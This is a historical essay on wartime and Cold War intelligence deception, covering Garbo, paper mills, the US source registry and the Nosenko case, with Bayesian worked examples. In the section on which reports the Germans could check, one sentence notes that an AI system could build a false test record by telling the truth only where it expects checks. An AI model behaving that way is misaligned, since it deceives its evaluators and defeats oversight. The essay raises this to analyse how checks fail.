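An agent also needed an excuse for whatever he failed to report. One of Garbo's imaginary sub-agents lived in Liverpool, where a real spy would have seen too much of the preparations for the invasion of North Africa in November 1942. MI5 gave this man a lingering illness, then killed him off and put a death notice in the *Liverpool Daily Post*. The Germans sent their sympathy to his widow. Gaps in reporting can expose a double agent, but a German officer who noticed this one would have found the death notice on file to explain it.

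### True reports that arrived too late

Another sub-agent, who watched the Clyde, wrote a letter before the North African landings reporting that a convoy of troopships and warships had left port in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the invasion, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to give any warning. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but "your last reports were magnificent". Anyone keeping a tally of Garbo's accuracy would have counted this useless letter as a success.

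MI5 planned something similar for the Normandy landings on 6 June 1944. On 5 June Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at three the next morning. He was going to report that troops at a camp in Southampton had received their embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and that the invasion force seemed about to leave for France. The message would have given the Germans a few hours' notice at most. The German operator wasn't listening at the agreed time, and the Germans understood what they had missed only after the landings. Garbo sent an indignant complaint. The Germans credited him with a timely warning, although they had never had a chance to use it.

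### The message of 9 June 1944

The Allies could not hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk, so they tried to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that a larger attack would follow in the Pas de Calais, further east. This attack would supposedly come from the First US Army Group, a largely fictitious force in south-east England under General George Patton. Garbo and other double agents had spent months reporting where its units were.

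On 9 June Garbo sent a long message, supposedly after a conference with his agents. He claimed there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the invasion; the real number was about 50. He pointed out that none of Patton's formations had taken part, and concluded that the main attack was still to come in the Pas de Calais. He asked for the message to go urgently to the German High Command.

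Two days later Berlin told its Madrid station that Garbo's reports from the past week had been "confirmed without exception". Nobody could yet have confirmed the main claim of the 9 June message, because it was a prediction.

German troop movements fit the view that the High Command believed him. Immediately after the message arrived, two armoured divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais, and an infantry division that had orders to leave the area stayed. According to Masterman, the Germans kept about seven divisions there for a fortnight instead of sending them towards Cherbourg. MI5 says 21 divisions stayed in the area through July and August.

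It is harder to say how much of this was due to Garbo. In a case summary published as The National Archives' *GARBO* (2004), Harris wrote that the network "unquestionably influenced" German strategy, but he had invented half of that network. Hitler already thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely target, and the Allies supported the story with fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Masterman refused to divide the credit between these methods. The evidence that the Germans trusted Garbo is much stronger, because they said so repeatedly in their own messages.

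### Reading the Germans' opinion of him

Deceivers usually have to guess whether anyone believes them, but the British could often find out by decrypting the wireless messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. These messages, which Masterman calls "secret sources", showed whether an agent's reports reached Berlin and what officials there thought of them.

The Twenty Committee needed this information because if the Germans distrusted an agent, they might take his messages to mean the opposite and work out that Normandy was the real target. Early in 1944 the decrypts indicated that Garbo and a double agent codenamed Tricycle had the best reputations with the Germans. They also eased British doubts about Brutus, a Polish officer whom the Germans had let "escape" from prison to spy for them. Until the summer of 1942, some committee members were not allowed to know about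 the decrypts, which Masterman says made their discussions of agents unreal.

MI5 also looked for signs of trust in how much the Germans paid each agent and what they asked him next. Another sign was that the Germans sent Garbo a cypher that their own intelligence stations were using.

The Germans had no comparable view of MI5, and the officers who knew Garbo best had reasons not to doubt him. Any member of the Abwehr could recruit and run an agent, and his prestige and probably his income depended on that agent's reputation. If Berlin doubted an agent, the officer running him defended him. CIA officers complained of similar incentives in 1976. MI5 once deliberately made glaring mistakes in running one agent, hoping the Germans would see that he was under British control and think the others genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

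Even a false report did not necessarily count against an agent. When an invasion of Norway did not happen, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest agent. Masterman found that no agent lost his standing because of the Normandy deception, and that the Germans thought more highly of those who took a leading part in it. In July 1944 the Germans told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross. His being Spanish complicated the award, so Madrid suggested enrolling him retrospectively in the Blue Division, the Spanish volunteers who had fought for Germany. The British gave him an MBE that December.

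### What ten true reports prove

The Germans trusted Garbo partly because they had checked many of his reports and found them true. It was reasonable to infer from this that he was probably genuine, but the strength of that inference depends on what else he might have been.

Suppose an officer again starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a source is genuine. A genuine source sometimes makes mistakes, so his reports prove true 90% of the time. A controlled agent's reports prove true 85% of the time, because his controllers mostly give him facts. An inventor's reports prove true 30% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The officer checks ten reports, and all are true. Each row of the table compares a genuine source with one alternative.

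| Alternative | Likelihood ratio for one true report | Ratio for ten | New odds that the source is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 236,196 to 1 |
| Controlled agent | 0.90 ÷ 0.85 = 1.06 | about 1.8 | about 7 to 1 |

Ten true reports practically rule out a fabricator. But if the alternative is that the source is a controlled agent, they raise the probability that the source is genuine only from 80% to 88%. Even that increase assumes the ten reports were independent.

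The controllers can also choose how accurate their agent is. If they match the genuine source's 90%, his record is no evidence either way. If they make him too accurate, at 95%, ten true reports lower the probability that he is genuine from 80% to about 70%, because a real spy would be more likely to have made a mistake.

A service that takes this last possibility too seriously can reject its best sources. The Cambridge Five were excellent British agents for the Soviet Union, and one of them, Anthony Blunt, worked inside MI5. In 1943 Moscow decided that their intelligence was too good to be true and that they must be part of a British deception. According to MI5, Moscow did not accept that they were genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings.

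### Which reports the Germans could check

The 85% in the example describes only checked reports, which are not a random sample of everything an agent sends. A service can check a report only if it has other evidence on the same subject, such as aerial photographs, newspapers or prisoners' statements, and it often has to wait until the event is over. A deceiver who can guess which reports the other side will be able to check can tell the truth in those and lie in the rest. A good test record for an AI system has the same weakness if the system can detect which of its answers people will check.

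The imaginary army group depended on this difference. Garbo and the other agents reported both real and fictitious divisions in England. When the real ones reached France, the Germans captured prisoners from them and found that the agents had identified them correctly, so they trusted the agents about the divisions still in England, many of which did not exist. The accurate reports were a poor guide to the others because only real divisions could turn up in France.

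Tate, another double agent, used the same method at sea in 1945. The British wanted to keep German submarines out of certain areas but had no mines to lay there, so Tate began passing on stories from an invented friend on a minelaying ship. Some were about real submarines that the British had sunk by other means, and Tate sent these before the Germans knew the details. Red Cross reports of survivors later confirmed the losses, which raised the friend's reputation. The Germans also believed his stories about minefields that did not exist. After a submarine happened to strike a mine in the same general area, they closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own boats.

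The British could mislead the Germans even with a true location. In the winter of 1944–45 the Germans were firing V-2 rockets at London and could calculate when each one would land, but they relied on agents to learn where. The British had the agents report real explosions in central London, but with the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. If the Germans checked, they would find that the explosions had happened, and they would conclude that the short rockets were hitting the centre and didn't need to go further. Over four weeks early in 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it was well outside London.

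### Saving the lie for the decisive report

A commander usually has to decide whether to believe the next report, especially if he might move an army because of it. Suppose the officer in the example has ruled out an inventor and has his ten true reports. If a controlled agent would be as truthful as before, the chance that the next report is true is about 89%. But his controllers have been building his reputation for exactly this occasion. If they will certainly lie now, the report can be true only if the source is genuine, and the chance falls to 88% of 90%, or about 79%. It was 72% before the officer checked anything, so ten true reports have added only seven percentage points.

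The British planned it this way. They were willing to run agents for years with little immediate benefit because they expected one great deception to justify the whole effort. They also assumed that this deception would expose the agents and end the system. Masterman compared the work to holding shares in a doubtful gold mine, where an investor is tempted to take a small early profit but can make a fortune only by risking everything.

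A long record therefore gives less protection against deception in the most important report than in an ordinary one. Alexander Smirnov, an FBI informant for many years, later admitted inventing a bribery allegation. He was not a double agent like Garbo, but his earlier reports also could not guarantee that his most important one was true.

### What the truth costs a deceiver

A deceiver gives something up when he feeds an opponent true information, though, and he cannot lie whenever he likes. If a controlled agent's checkable reports were true only half the time, he would have about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row, compared with about one in three for the genuine source in the example. A service that checks carefully can therefore force its opponent to supply a lot of true information before each lie.

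Two of MI5's agents, Mutt and Jeff, helped to threaten Norway with invasion at least three times in 1943 alone, and by the later part of the war their reputations were too damaged for them to continue. Other agents had to stop because they could not answer German questions without giving away too much. Father, a Belgian pilot, was posted overseas in June 1943 because the questions the Germans asked him had become dangerously good.

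Masterman agreed that a double agent is a liability while his reputation is growing, and that a bigger deception requires a bigger sacrifice. But he thought the sacrifice had usually been modest. Many agents became established without revealing anything especially secret, and even an important fact could do almost no harm if it was delivered late. The harm done by feed material therefore limits deception only if the receiving service considers how valuable the facts were when they arrived. The CIA's later dispute over the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was partly about how much his information had harmed Moscow.

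The Germans could have tested the North African letter more simply by asking how often a genuine spy's true warning would arrive too late. Suppose 40% of a genuine source's true warnings about major operations arrive too late, compared with 90% of a controlled agent's. One late warning then lowers the odds that the source is genuine from 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1, which is worse than the 4 to 1 the officer started with. Wartime post was slow, so a single late letter would be weak evidence, but a series of them would be much harder to explain.

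Garbo came closest to being exposed because of Johnny Jebsen, an Abwehr officer in Lisbon, rather than because of anything Garbo reported. Jebsen had secretly begun helping the British in 1943, and he told them enough to catch Garbo if Garbo had been a real German spy. If Jebsen defected openly and MI5 then left Garbo at liberty, the Germans would realise that Garbo was already under British control. MI5 decided it was safer to leave Jebsen where he was. Harris was worried enough to recommend at the end of February 1944 that Garbo take no part in the Normandy deception.

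In early May the Germans tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany, apparently because they suspected his financial dealings. MI5 had to close down Tricycle's network because Jebsen could betray it, but went on using Garbo. The Allies landed in Normandy a month later, before the Germans had worked out what Jebsen knew.

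## Paper mills and paid fabricators after 1945

Juan Pujol invented reports in Lisbon because he hoped they would get him into British service. A few years later, people all over occupied Germany, Austria and Italy were inventing reports for a living. Some worked alone, while others ran paper mills, which produced reports in bulk and sold them to several intelligence services at once.

### Many buyers and closed borders

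In *Prussian Nobleman, SS Officer, and CIA Agent*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal, Ruffner (1998) compares these sellers with the black-marketeers of the same years. The war had left many former intelligence and police officers with no job and sometimes no country. They knew what a good report looked like and could often name a few people still living on the Soviet side. Ruffner quotes a retired CIA officer who remembered them offering invented spy networks to eleven organisations, all "elbowing and shoving each other to buy the stuff". The buyers included the US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC), the French, the Italian Carabinieri and Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet bloc.

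These buyers were eager to know what was happening behind borders that their own officers could hardly cross. If a seller reported that a Hungarian regiment had moved to a new barracks, nobody in Salzburg could go and check. The buyer could see only that the report was long, neatly typed and delivered every week. He also had competitors, so if he pressed a seller about his sources, the seller could take the information to a buyer who asked fewer questions.

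A service that did catch a fabricator usually just stopped paying him. In 1948 a CIA officer reported that the Gehlen organisation, the forerunner of West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had hired informants whom the CIA's Munich base had dropped because their information was worthless. US Army units took on others whom the CIA's predecessors had dismissed. In December 1946 headquarters had advised its counterintelligence officers in Germany to let such people go their own way, while regretting that anyone would pay so much for "very low grade and mostly unverifiable information". Dropping a fabricator saved the service some money, but he stayed in business, and his reports could reach it again through the next buyer.

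### How one report became three

Paper mills took their material from newspapers, radio broadcasts and conversations with refugees, and some of it was true. Their main deception was to disguise where it came from. For example, a refugee who left Hungary in March might mention that he saw tanks at a railway station. In June the mill would report that "a source in the railway directorate" had seen tanks moving west. This would make an old sighting by a passer-by look like recent information from someone with access to the timetables.

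Inventing sub-sources also let a seller claim expenses for them and blame them for mistakes. According to a CIA dispatch of 19 March 1953, a fabricator in Vienna supplied information about a nonexistent Communist "general staff" and attributed it to a secretary in the office of a party propaganda official. She was a clever choice because a secretary could plausibly see such papers, and a buyer could not approach her without endangering her.

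The seller could then sell the same report to a second customer, perhaps through a middleman and with the wording changed. When the two services exchanged information, each would find that the other's secret source agreed with its own. Neither would normally reveal its source's identity, so the secrecy that protects genuine agents also hid the fact that both had bought from the same man.

The effect on an analyst can be large. Suppose he thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each supporting report is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. He receives the claim from an American, a British and a French service.

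| What lies behind the three reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 27 to 1 |
| One genuine source, sold three times | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| One inventor, sold three times | 1 | 1 to 1 |

An analyst who assumes the first row applies will be 96% sure of the claim. If the third row applies, he has learned nothing about whether the claim is true, because the inventor would have made it either way.

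### Scattolini's reports from the Vatican

The best-known early case began in 1944, after the Allies took Rome, when Virgilio Scattolini started selling accounts of the Pope's private conversations and the Vatican's diplomatic messages. Scattolini was an Italian journalist who had written erotic novels and later reviewed films for *L'Osservatore Romano*, the Vatican newspaper. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, bought his accounts and codenamed the material VESSEL.

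The Vatican was neutral, and both Japan and the United States had representatives there, so it was a believable place to hear about peace talks. Its newspaper printed lists of papal audiences. A fabricator could start with a real audience and make up the conversation, and anyone who checked would find that the visit had taken place. In early 1945 the OSS sent President Roosevelt some of the VESSEL reports, including several about Japanese interest in a negotiated peace.

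In February 1945 Scattolini described a meeting between Ken Harada, the Japanese ambassador to the Vatican, and Myron Taylor, Roosevelt's envoy to the Pope. American officials asked Taylor, who said it had never happened. Until then, Scattolini had mostly reported on conversations that no American had attended. By including Taylor, he unintentionally gave his customers a known-answer question. They should probably have tested him this way earlier, although it is hard to see which of his papal conversations they could have checked.

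Two branches of the OSS in Rome bought Scattolini's material through different middlemen, so the resale problem could arise even within one agency. He also had other customers, and in 1948 an Italian court convicted him for his fabrications.

### The Association of Hungarian Veterans

András Zákó, a former head of Hungarian military intelligence, lived in Salzburg after the war and led the Association of Hungarian Veterans (MHBK, from its Hungarian initials). Unlike Scattolini, he had the background for the work. The MHBK also once had real sources in Hungary, but it lost most of the good ones as the Communist authorities tightened control.

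Cold War Vignettes' *The Golden Years of Intelligence Entrepreneurship in Austria and Germany, Part Two* (2022) describes Zákó's attempt to find American customers in 1951. His go-between was Ladislas Faragó, a Hungarian-born journalist then consulting for Radio Free Europe. Faragó told a US Air Force general that Zákó was offering the services of an underground organisation trained to collect intelligence. He then met Zákó in Munich for two days. According to Faragó, Zákó offered 400 couriers to travel into Hungary and was willing to kidnap anyone Radio Free Europe suggested.

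Faragó wanted Radio Free Europe and the Air Force to run the network together. That April he explained the plan to two CIA officers posing as Air Force representatives. According to a CIA report, he promised benefits including escape routes for airmen shot down over Hungary and "accurate and voluminous information". The officers were unimpressed and predicted good business for "the intelligence factories of Austria". Radio Free Europe had not authorised any of this, and Faragó's contract ended the following January.

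By February 1952 the CIA had a much lower figure for Zákó's resources. He admitted that he could reasonably depend on at most nine people in Hungary, and his intelligence chief said that the MHBK no longer had organised sources or regular communications there. Cold War Vignettes quotes a CIA study which concluded that the group's reports came entirely from refugee interviews and cleverly rewritten publications, with some outright fabrication added. The CIA had the figure of 400 couriers only from Faragó, who may have exaggerated, but it is hard to see how nine people could have kept even 40 couriers busy.

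The MHBK also seems to have sold its reports more than once. A hard-to-read CIA document in the files on Josef Urban, an Austrian intelligence dealer, mentions an agreement to supply MHBK reporting for a regular payment. In 1950 a man connected with the group was apparently passing its information to one service while allegedly also supplying the French.

Some of Zákó's fellow exiles thought he was worse than a fabricator. In March 1953 the CIA's Salzburg base forwarded accusations by one of them, Sandor Banhegyi, that Hungarian intelligence had penetrated the MHBK and that its leaders were crooks and traitors to the Hungarian cause. Exiles often made such accusations against each other, and Banhegyi's word alone would prove little, but Communist security services did penetrate the MHBK and similar groups. A customer could therefore be buying both inventions and enemy-controlled information,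 and the tests for one would not necessarily detect the other.

### Josef Urban and his customers

Urban had worked for the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, and later helped found an underground Nazi movement. According to the Vienna dispatch, a police director in Upper Austria suppressed the evidence against him when the British and Americans prosecuted the movement's leaders. Between 1947 and 1949 the two men were the main agents of an expensive CIC operation that delivered huge amounts of fabricated information about Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Austrian Communist Party.

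Urban kept selling after he was exposed. In early 1953 he was selling to the British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) and to the Gehlen organisation, which the CIA had taken over from the US Army in 1949. On 16 March a CIA officer had lunch in Vienna with a British acquaintance who was speaking for SIS, and they compared what they knew. The CIA officer asked whether Urban had other customers, and the British officer did not think so. The CIA officer then told him that the French were also getting some of the material.

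The British officer had a list of names that Urban had given SIS as members of his network. The CIA had no record of any of them. This is weak evidence against Urban, because a genuine cleaner or clerk would probably not have been in the CIA's files either. SIS had no interest in the gossip he supplied, but it thought his waste paper from Soviet offices in Austria was worth having. A fabricator could therefore invent a network and still supply some real material, and a customer who checked one of the Soviet documents would find it authentic.

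The CIA officer brought a proposal from the agency's base at Gehlen's headquarters. Urban's customers would "gang up" on him, demand full details of his operations and jointly pay one price for everything he produced, which they would all receive. If, for example, three services had each been paying him 1,000 schillings a month for the same reports and now split a single payment of 1,000, his income would fall by two-thirds. They would also know that they shared one source, so they could no longer mistake his reports for confirmation of one another.

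The British officer liked the idea but was unsure how to bring in the French, with whom the CIA had no contact in Vienna. The services' secrecy toward one another had made Urban's business possible, and now all his customers would have to tell him at the same time, or he could play them off against each other. That seemed to require a meeting where intelligence officers of five nationalities would show their faces to one another and to Urban. The two men considered sending one representative with recognition signals from the others, and agreed to wait for their superiors' reactions.

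Pooling the purchases would not have shown whether the reports were true, even if it had worked. The demand for details of his network might have helped, if the customers checked the answers and were willing to stop buying.

The CIA officer also suggested that Soviet intelligence might be letting Urban collect its waste paper, or even planting it, to build a channel for later deception. The British officer reasonably thought the operation was too crude for that, but neither man could rule out a Soviet connection. A 1952 report had linked Urban with Richard Kauder, a former German intelligence agent whom the CIA suspected of working for the Soviets.

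### The February 1952 study

*Paper Mills and Fabrication*, the study that described the MHBK as a mill, covered the whole market. It defined a paper mill as a source whose main aim was to spread its product as widely as possible, usually to promote an exile political cause and help pay for an exile organisation. A mill's output mixed real information with published news, propaganda and invention, and was often so bulky and obscure in origin that nobody could evaluate it. The study used "fabricator" only for people or groups who had no real agents and worked for money or a political purpose. By these definitions, a mill's reports could be partly true, which made the mill harder to deal with because neither a few confirmed reports nor one false report showed whether it had sources.

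The estimate usually quoted from the study is that paper mills and fabricators supplied more than half of the intelligence reaching Washington on several countries behind the Iron Curtain. This is a share of reports, and a mill produces far more reports than a real agent can, so it does not follow that half of what American officials believed about Hungary, for example, was invented.

Customers in these cases mostly discovered the mills by investigating where reports came from. In the MHBK's case, Zákó and his intelligence chief admitted how little they had. Another discovery came from the files of an associate of Wilhelm Höttl, a former SD officer who had been Urban's superior in Vienna. The associate had been selling to the British, the French, the CIC and the Austrian police at the same time. His papers came to light after he disappeared in the Soviet zone, and according to the Vienna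 dispatch they clearly showed that Höttl had been processing his material for sale to other customers.

A report's content could also expose fabrication. An analyst who read Hungarian newspapers, for example, was well placed to recognise that the MHBK was rewriting publications. The CIA officers who met in 1976 said that case officers caught most fabrications and analysts few. But in the postwar market, the customer's case officer often dealt only with the head of a network, so he had little chance of discovering that a sub-source did not exist.

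### How badly the CIA was taken in

Historians disagree about how much damage the fabricators did. Ruffner, who worked on the CIA's History Staff, writes that the agency "generally avoided most of these intelligence fabricators", although it fell for some scams. He had good access to the files, but he was writing about his employer in its own journal.

His judgement is easier to reconcile with the 1952 estimate if the CIA seldom hired fabricators directly but received their reports from others. Urban's fabrications of 1947–49 went to the CIC. In 1952 he was supplying the Gehlen organisation, which the CIA sponsored, so the agency was helping to pay for his reports, and they reached its files, although it had not recruited him.

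In his doctoral thesis, *Their Need Was Great*, Cacciatore (2018) argues that historians have been too dismissive of the exiles. He studied American operations with White Russians and Ukrainians, using CIA records that became public in 2007. He concludes that the exiles collected a significant amount of intelligence, which policymakers valued and used in their planning. He acknowledges that it is almost impossible to trace exactly which sources produced the intelligence policymakers received.

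Cacciatore's evidence counters the claim that nobody wanted what these operations produced. It is weaker against the charge of fabrication, because readers can value a false report highly, as Roosevelt's staff and the German High Command both did. But his cases were Ukrainian and Russian networks, while the MHBK and Urban dealt mainly in Hungarian and Austrian information, and one exile group running a mill doesn't show that the others did.

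The journalists Mark Aarons and John Loftus argued in *Unholy Trinity* (1991) that Soviet intelligence had used exiles to deceive the West. Their main example was the White Russian general Anton Turkul, whose wartime network had supplied the Germans with impressive daily reports on the Red Army. British and American investigators concluded after the war that the reports could have come from the Soviets. Aarons and Loftus believed Moscow was building up the exiles' reputation for use against its next opponent, much as MI5 built up Garbo's. Cacciatore objects that they relied on a narrow set of documents and never established how much the West depended on the exiles' reports.

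### The first burn notices

The American intelligence agencies' first joint remedy was to tell one another which sources they were using. In the early summer of 1952, the CIA circulated a draft of its own rules on paper mills with the cover note *Paper Mills, Fabrications, and Source Control* (1952). In July, a committee of the heads of American intelligence approved a wider scheme. The papers are in a collection the CIA has released, *Interagency Source Registry* (1957).

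Under the 1952 scheme, each agency would send the CIA a description of its foreign sources. The form covered a source's scars, teeth, posture, travels, motives and pay, and how and from whom he got his information. Officers were to attach his photograph, fingerprints and a handwriting sample. The CIA would look him up in its files and warn the agency if he was a known or suspected fabricator. If a fabricator seemed likely to go on selling, the CIA would issue a report "burning" him, which the paper explained as "denouncing" him. This report, the origin of the burn notice, would go to other American agencies and, where necessary, to friendly foreign services.

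Agencies could also ask one another for full details of a source when a policy decision might depend on his report, or when he flatly contradicted what they already had on an important subject. This was sensible because it gave them access to the most closely held information when an error would do the most harm. The FBI, however, would not have to reveal the identities of its sources.

In February 1953 a working group proposed detailed terms for running the system. These included a register with a staff of no more than four, and only they could enter the room where it was kept. The group renamed the burn memorandum a "Drop Memorandum", because intelligence officers already used "burn" for destroying documents. It also wanted each memorandum to list every report based on the source's information, so that readers could find and reconsider those reports. The agencies did not approve these terms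 and did not take the matter up again for almost four years.

The CIA tried again with a new draft in January 1957. When the committee discussed it, representatives of the FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff said they did not expect to take an active part. The Air Force's director of intelligence questioned how far the rules should dictate what an agency did after a suspicious match. The CIA papers include a revised version from April, which the committee approved on 14 May.

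The new register needed much less information about each source. An agency filled in a form in five copies and kept the two that showed the source's name. The copies for the register showed his date and place of birth, the country where he worked and a code number whose prefix identified the agency. If no source on the register had the same date and place of birth, the staff telephoned the agency and returned one copy stamped "Recorded". If there was a match, they told both agencies, which had to settle the matter between themselves. An agency could therefore find out, without revealing its source's name, whether another agency was using him.

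Agencies also reported when they dropped a source, and gave a code for the reason.

| Code | Status or reason for discharge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Active |
| 2 | Potential |
| 3 | Paper mill or fabricator |
| 4 | Security |
| 5 | Compromise |
| 6 | Ineptitude |
| 7 | Black market, smuggling or other crime |
| 8 | Without prejudice |
| 9 | Unknown |

Another entry covered sources who had died. For codes 3 to 7, the agency had to supply the source's background and a summary of the case. The reason mattered to the next employer, who might happily hire a man dismissed because money had run out but would want to know if he was a fabricator. The 1957 rules kept the burn report and its name.

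The revision weakened the scheme in some ways. Under the January draft, agencies were still to avoid further dealings with a known fabricator, and the CIA was to help investigate suspects. Under the April rules, the agency using a source decided whether he was a fabricator, and another agency could read his file and hire him anyway. The April rules also dropped the requirement to list a fabricator's old reports. A burn notice therefore identified the man but not his earlier reports, so readers had to find those themselves. They could also overlook the notice, as they did in 2002 with a source on Iraq.

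### What a register can catch

The register was useful because the same people kept reappearing as sources. If the Army and the CIA were both paying one man, they would find out once both had registered him, and could stop counting his reports twice. If the Army had dropped someone as a fabricator, the Air Force would learn this before hiring him.

Matching by birth date and birthplace produces few false alarms. If the register held 500 men born in Budapest over a 40-year span, which contains about 14,600 possible birth dates, a new source from the city would have roughly a one in thirty chance of sharing a birth date with one of them. The two agencies could then compare files to see whether he was the same man. A bigger problem was that the match depended on the source's own account of when and where he was born. Many refugees had lost their papers, and a fabricator who changed his birth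 date along with his name would not match his earlier record. The rules also covered sub-sources, but a seller could invent a new set for each customer.

The register also covered only the American agencies that took part. In 1953 Urban's known customers were the British, the French and the Gehlen organisation, so the register would not have shown that all three were buying from him unless the CIA had entered Gehlen's sources and exchanged the data with its allies.

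An agency could know about a man's past and still use him. In 1947 headquarters told its officers in Austria that Otto von Bolschwing, a former SS officer, was a "shady character", and they turned him down. According to Ruffner, the CIA took him from the Gehlen organisation three years later, partly because he claimed to have wide coverage of Romania. It soon dropped his main Romanian connection, which was expensive and duplicated information already available in Italy. By the summer of 1951 the head of the base running him saw little hope that he would become a first-class agent, but the CIA transferred him to Salzburg instead of dismissing him. Nobody had shown that he was a fabricator, but his case suggests that a warning has limited effect on officers who believe they can make better use of a source than their predecessors did.

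A clean result does not rule out a person who has only just started to invent. Scattolini would have passed when he made his first sale in 1944, as would a genuine agent who loses his access and begins making things up under pressure to produce. A controlled agent can also pass. If Hungarian intelligence sent a new man across the border with his own birth certificate, the register would contain nothing against him, and the form would come back stamped "Recorded".

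## Nosenko and five ways to judge a suspected deceiver

In June 1962 Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was in Geneva to watch over the Soviet delegation to disarmament talks. He contacted an American diplomat there and began secretly meeting the CIA. He went home to Moscow that month and returned to Geneva in January 1964, this time asking for asylum. President Kennedy had died two months earlier, and the man arrested for shooting him, Lee Harvey Oswald, had lived in the Soviet Union from 1959 to 1962. Nosenko said he had worked on Oswald's case and had seen Oswald's KGB file after the murder. He said the KGB had never recruited or even interviewed Oswald.

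By then the CIA officers in charge of the case believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them. They brought him to the United States and, from April 1964, held him in isolation for about three and a half years, hoping he would confess, but he never did. In 1967 Richard Helms, by then the agency's director, took the case away from them. The Office of Security reinvestigated it and concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the CIA later employed him as an adviser.

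Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer who later taught analysts how to reason, read both sides' papers. According to the CIA's memorial article *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, the long paper against Nosenko persuaded him first, and then the reply by Bruce Solie of the Office of Security persuaded him of the opposite. Wondering how both could seem so convincing, he decided that one was a prosecutor's brief and the other a defence lawyer's answer, and that each side had picked the evidence it wanted. In "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment" (1987), he sorted the arguments by the kind of test they relied on.

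| Approach | What the officer asks | Answer in Nosenko's case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Did the KGB have a reason to send him? | Yes |
| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Did he make errors or contradict himself? | Yes, many times |
| Litmus test | Did he agree with a source the CIA already trusted? | Often not |
| Cost accounting | Did he reveal more than the KGB would sacrifice? | Probably, but officers disagreed |
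| Predictive test | Did later events fit the theory that he was a plant? | Mostly not |

### Why the KGB might have sent him

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, thought that the KGB had sent Nosenko to contradict him, draw investigators away from his leads and protect the Soviet spies he might expose. The KGB had a second possible motive for sending Nosenko, because Moscow wanted Americans to believe that it had not been involved in Kennedy's murder.

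These motives were plausible, but an intelligence service nearly always has some reason to deceive its main opponent, so the CIA could have found one for any Soviet volunteer. The two motives also fit together awkwardly, because nobody in June 1962 could have been preparing a story about Kennedy's killer. The KGB would have had to send Nosenko to protect its spies and then reuse him for something unrelated.

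Arguments about motive gave no better grounds for clearing him. According to MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko*, the agency decided that the KGB would send a false defector to deny ties to Oswald only if it had not been behind Kennedy's assassination. A guilty KGB would surely have had at least as much reason to send one. A lack of motive might count in a source's favour, but only if the officer is confident of having considered everything the other side might want.

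### Errors with innocent causes

Much of the case against Nosenko consisted of false statements, contradictions and gaps in his knowledge. John Hart, a retired CIA officer who had spent six months of 1976 reviewing the files, gave a House of Representatives committee some ordinary explanations for these in *Testimony of John Hart* (1978).

One factor was Nosenko's drinking. On his way to each meeting in 1962, he visited four or five bars to check whether anyone was following him, and had a scotch and soda in each. The CIA officers then gave him more to drink. He told Hart that he had been drunk at all the meetings and had sometimes exaggerated the importance of his work. This was Nosenko's own account, given 16 years later, but the boasting would explain some of the false claims about his career.

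Language was another problem. The officer who took notes at the meetings did not speak Russian fluently, and the CIA's "transcripts" came from his notes instead of the tape recordings. A Soviet defector working for the agency compared the two and found about 150 discrepancies in a quick check. Hart found no sign that anyone had asked the defector for a full comparison. For instance, Nosenko had said that he attended the Frunze naval preparatory school. In the transcript, he claimed to have graduated from the Frunze Military Academy, roughly the Soviet West Point, and the CIA counted this against him as a lie.

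Hart also blamed Nosenko's memory, citing his score of 7 on the memory part of an intelligence test, where the average was 10. That score is less striking than Hart made it sound, because about one person in six scores that low and Nosenko took the test after 11 weeks in isolation.

Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva and directed the case until 1967, answered Hart two months later. In *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Tennent H. Bagley*, Bagley (1978) said he could still remember at least twenty clear untruths and a dozen cases in which Nosenko did not know things that his supposed job required him to know. Drink could not explain what Nosenko said in detention, where he had none. Bagley also complained that the CIA found a separate excuse for each doubt and never considered the doubts together.

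This is a reasonable complaint, because weak evidence can add up. Suppose that each of twenty errors is 1.2 times as likely from a plant as from a genuine defector. If the errors are independent, the full set is about 38 times (1.2²⁰) as likely from a plant, and odds of 4 to 1 that the man is genuine would fall to about 1 to 10. But if all twenty come from one set of bad notes, they are little stronger as evidence than a single error, and the odds stay above 3 to 1. Some of Nosenko's errors shared a cause, though nobody has shown how many.

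Bagley later published twenty questions about the case in his book *Spy Wars*. According to *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009), a CIA historian's review of the literature, Bagley claimed that a "no" to any one of them would be enough to discredit Nosenko. That standard is too strict, because a genuine defector who independently had a 95% chance of passing each question would have only a 36% chance of passing all twenty.

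The experiments on repeated interviews do not support Bagley's view that a man's stories about events he had lived through should come out the same each time. A contradiction is a good reason to look for its cause, but it points to deception only after the officer has ruled out innocent causes. A consistent story would not have cleared Nosenko either.

### The story about Oswald

Nosenko's account of Oswald is harder to excuse. Bagley pointed out that Nosenko told it to the CIA and FBI before anyone mistreated him, and told it again years afterwards. Nosenko also insisted that he had taken part in the decisions about Oswald himself and would have known of any interview, so his account can't be excused on the grounds that another part of the KGB kept one secret.

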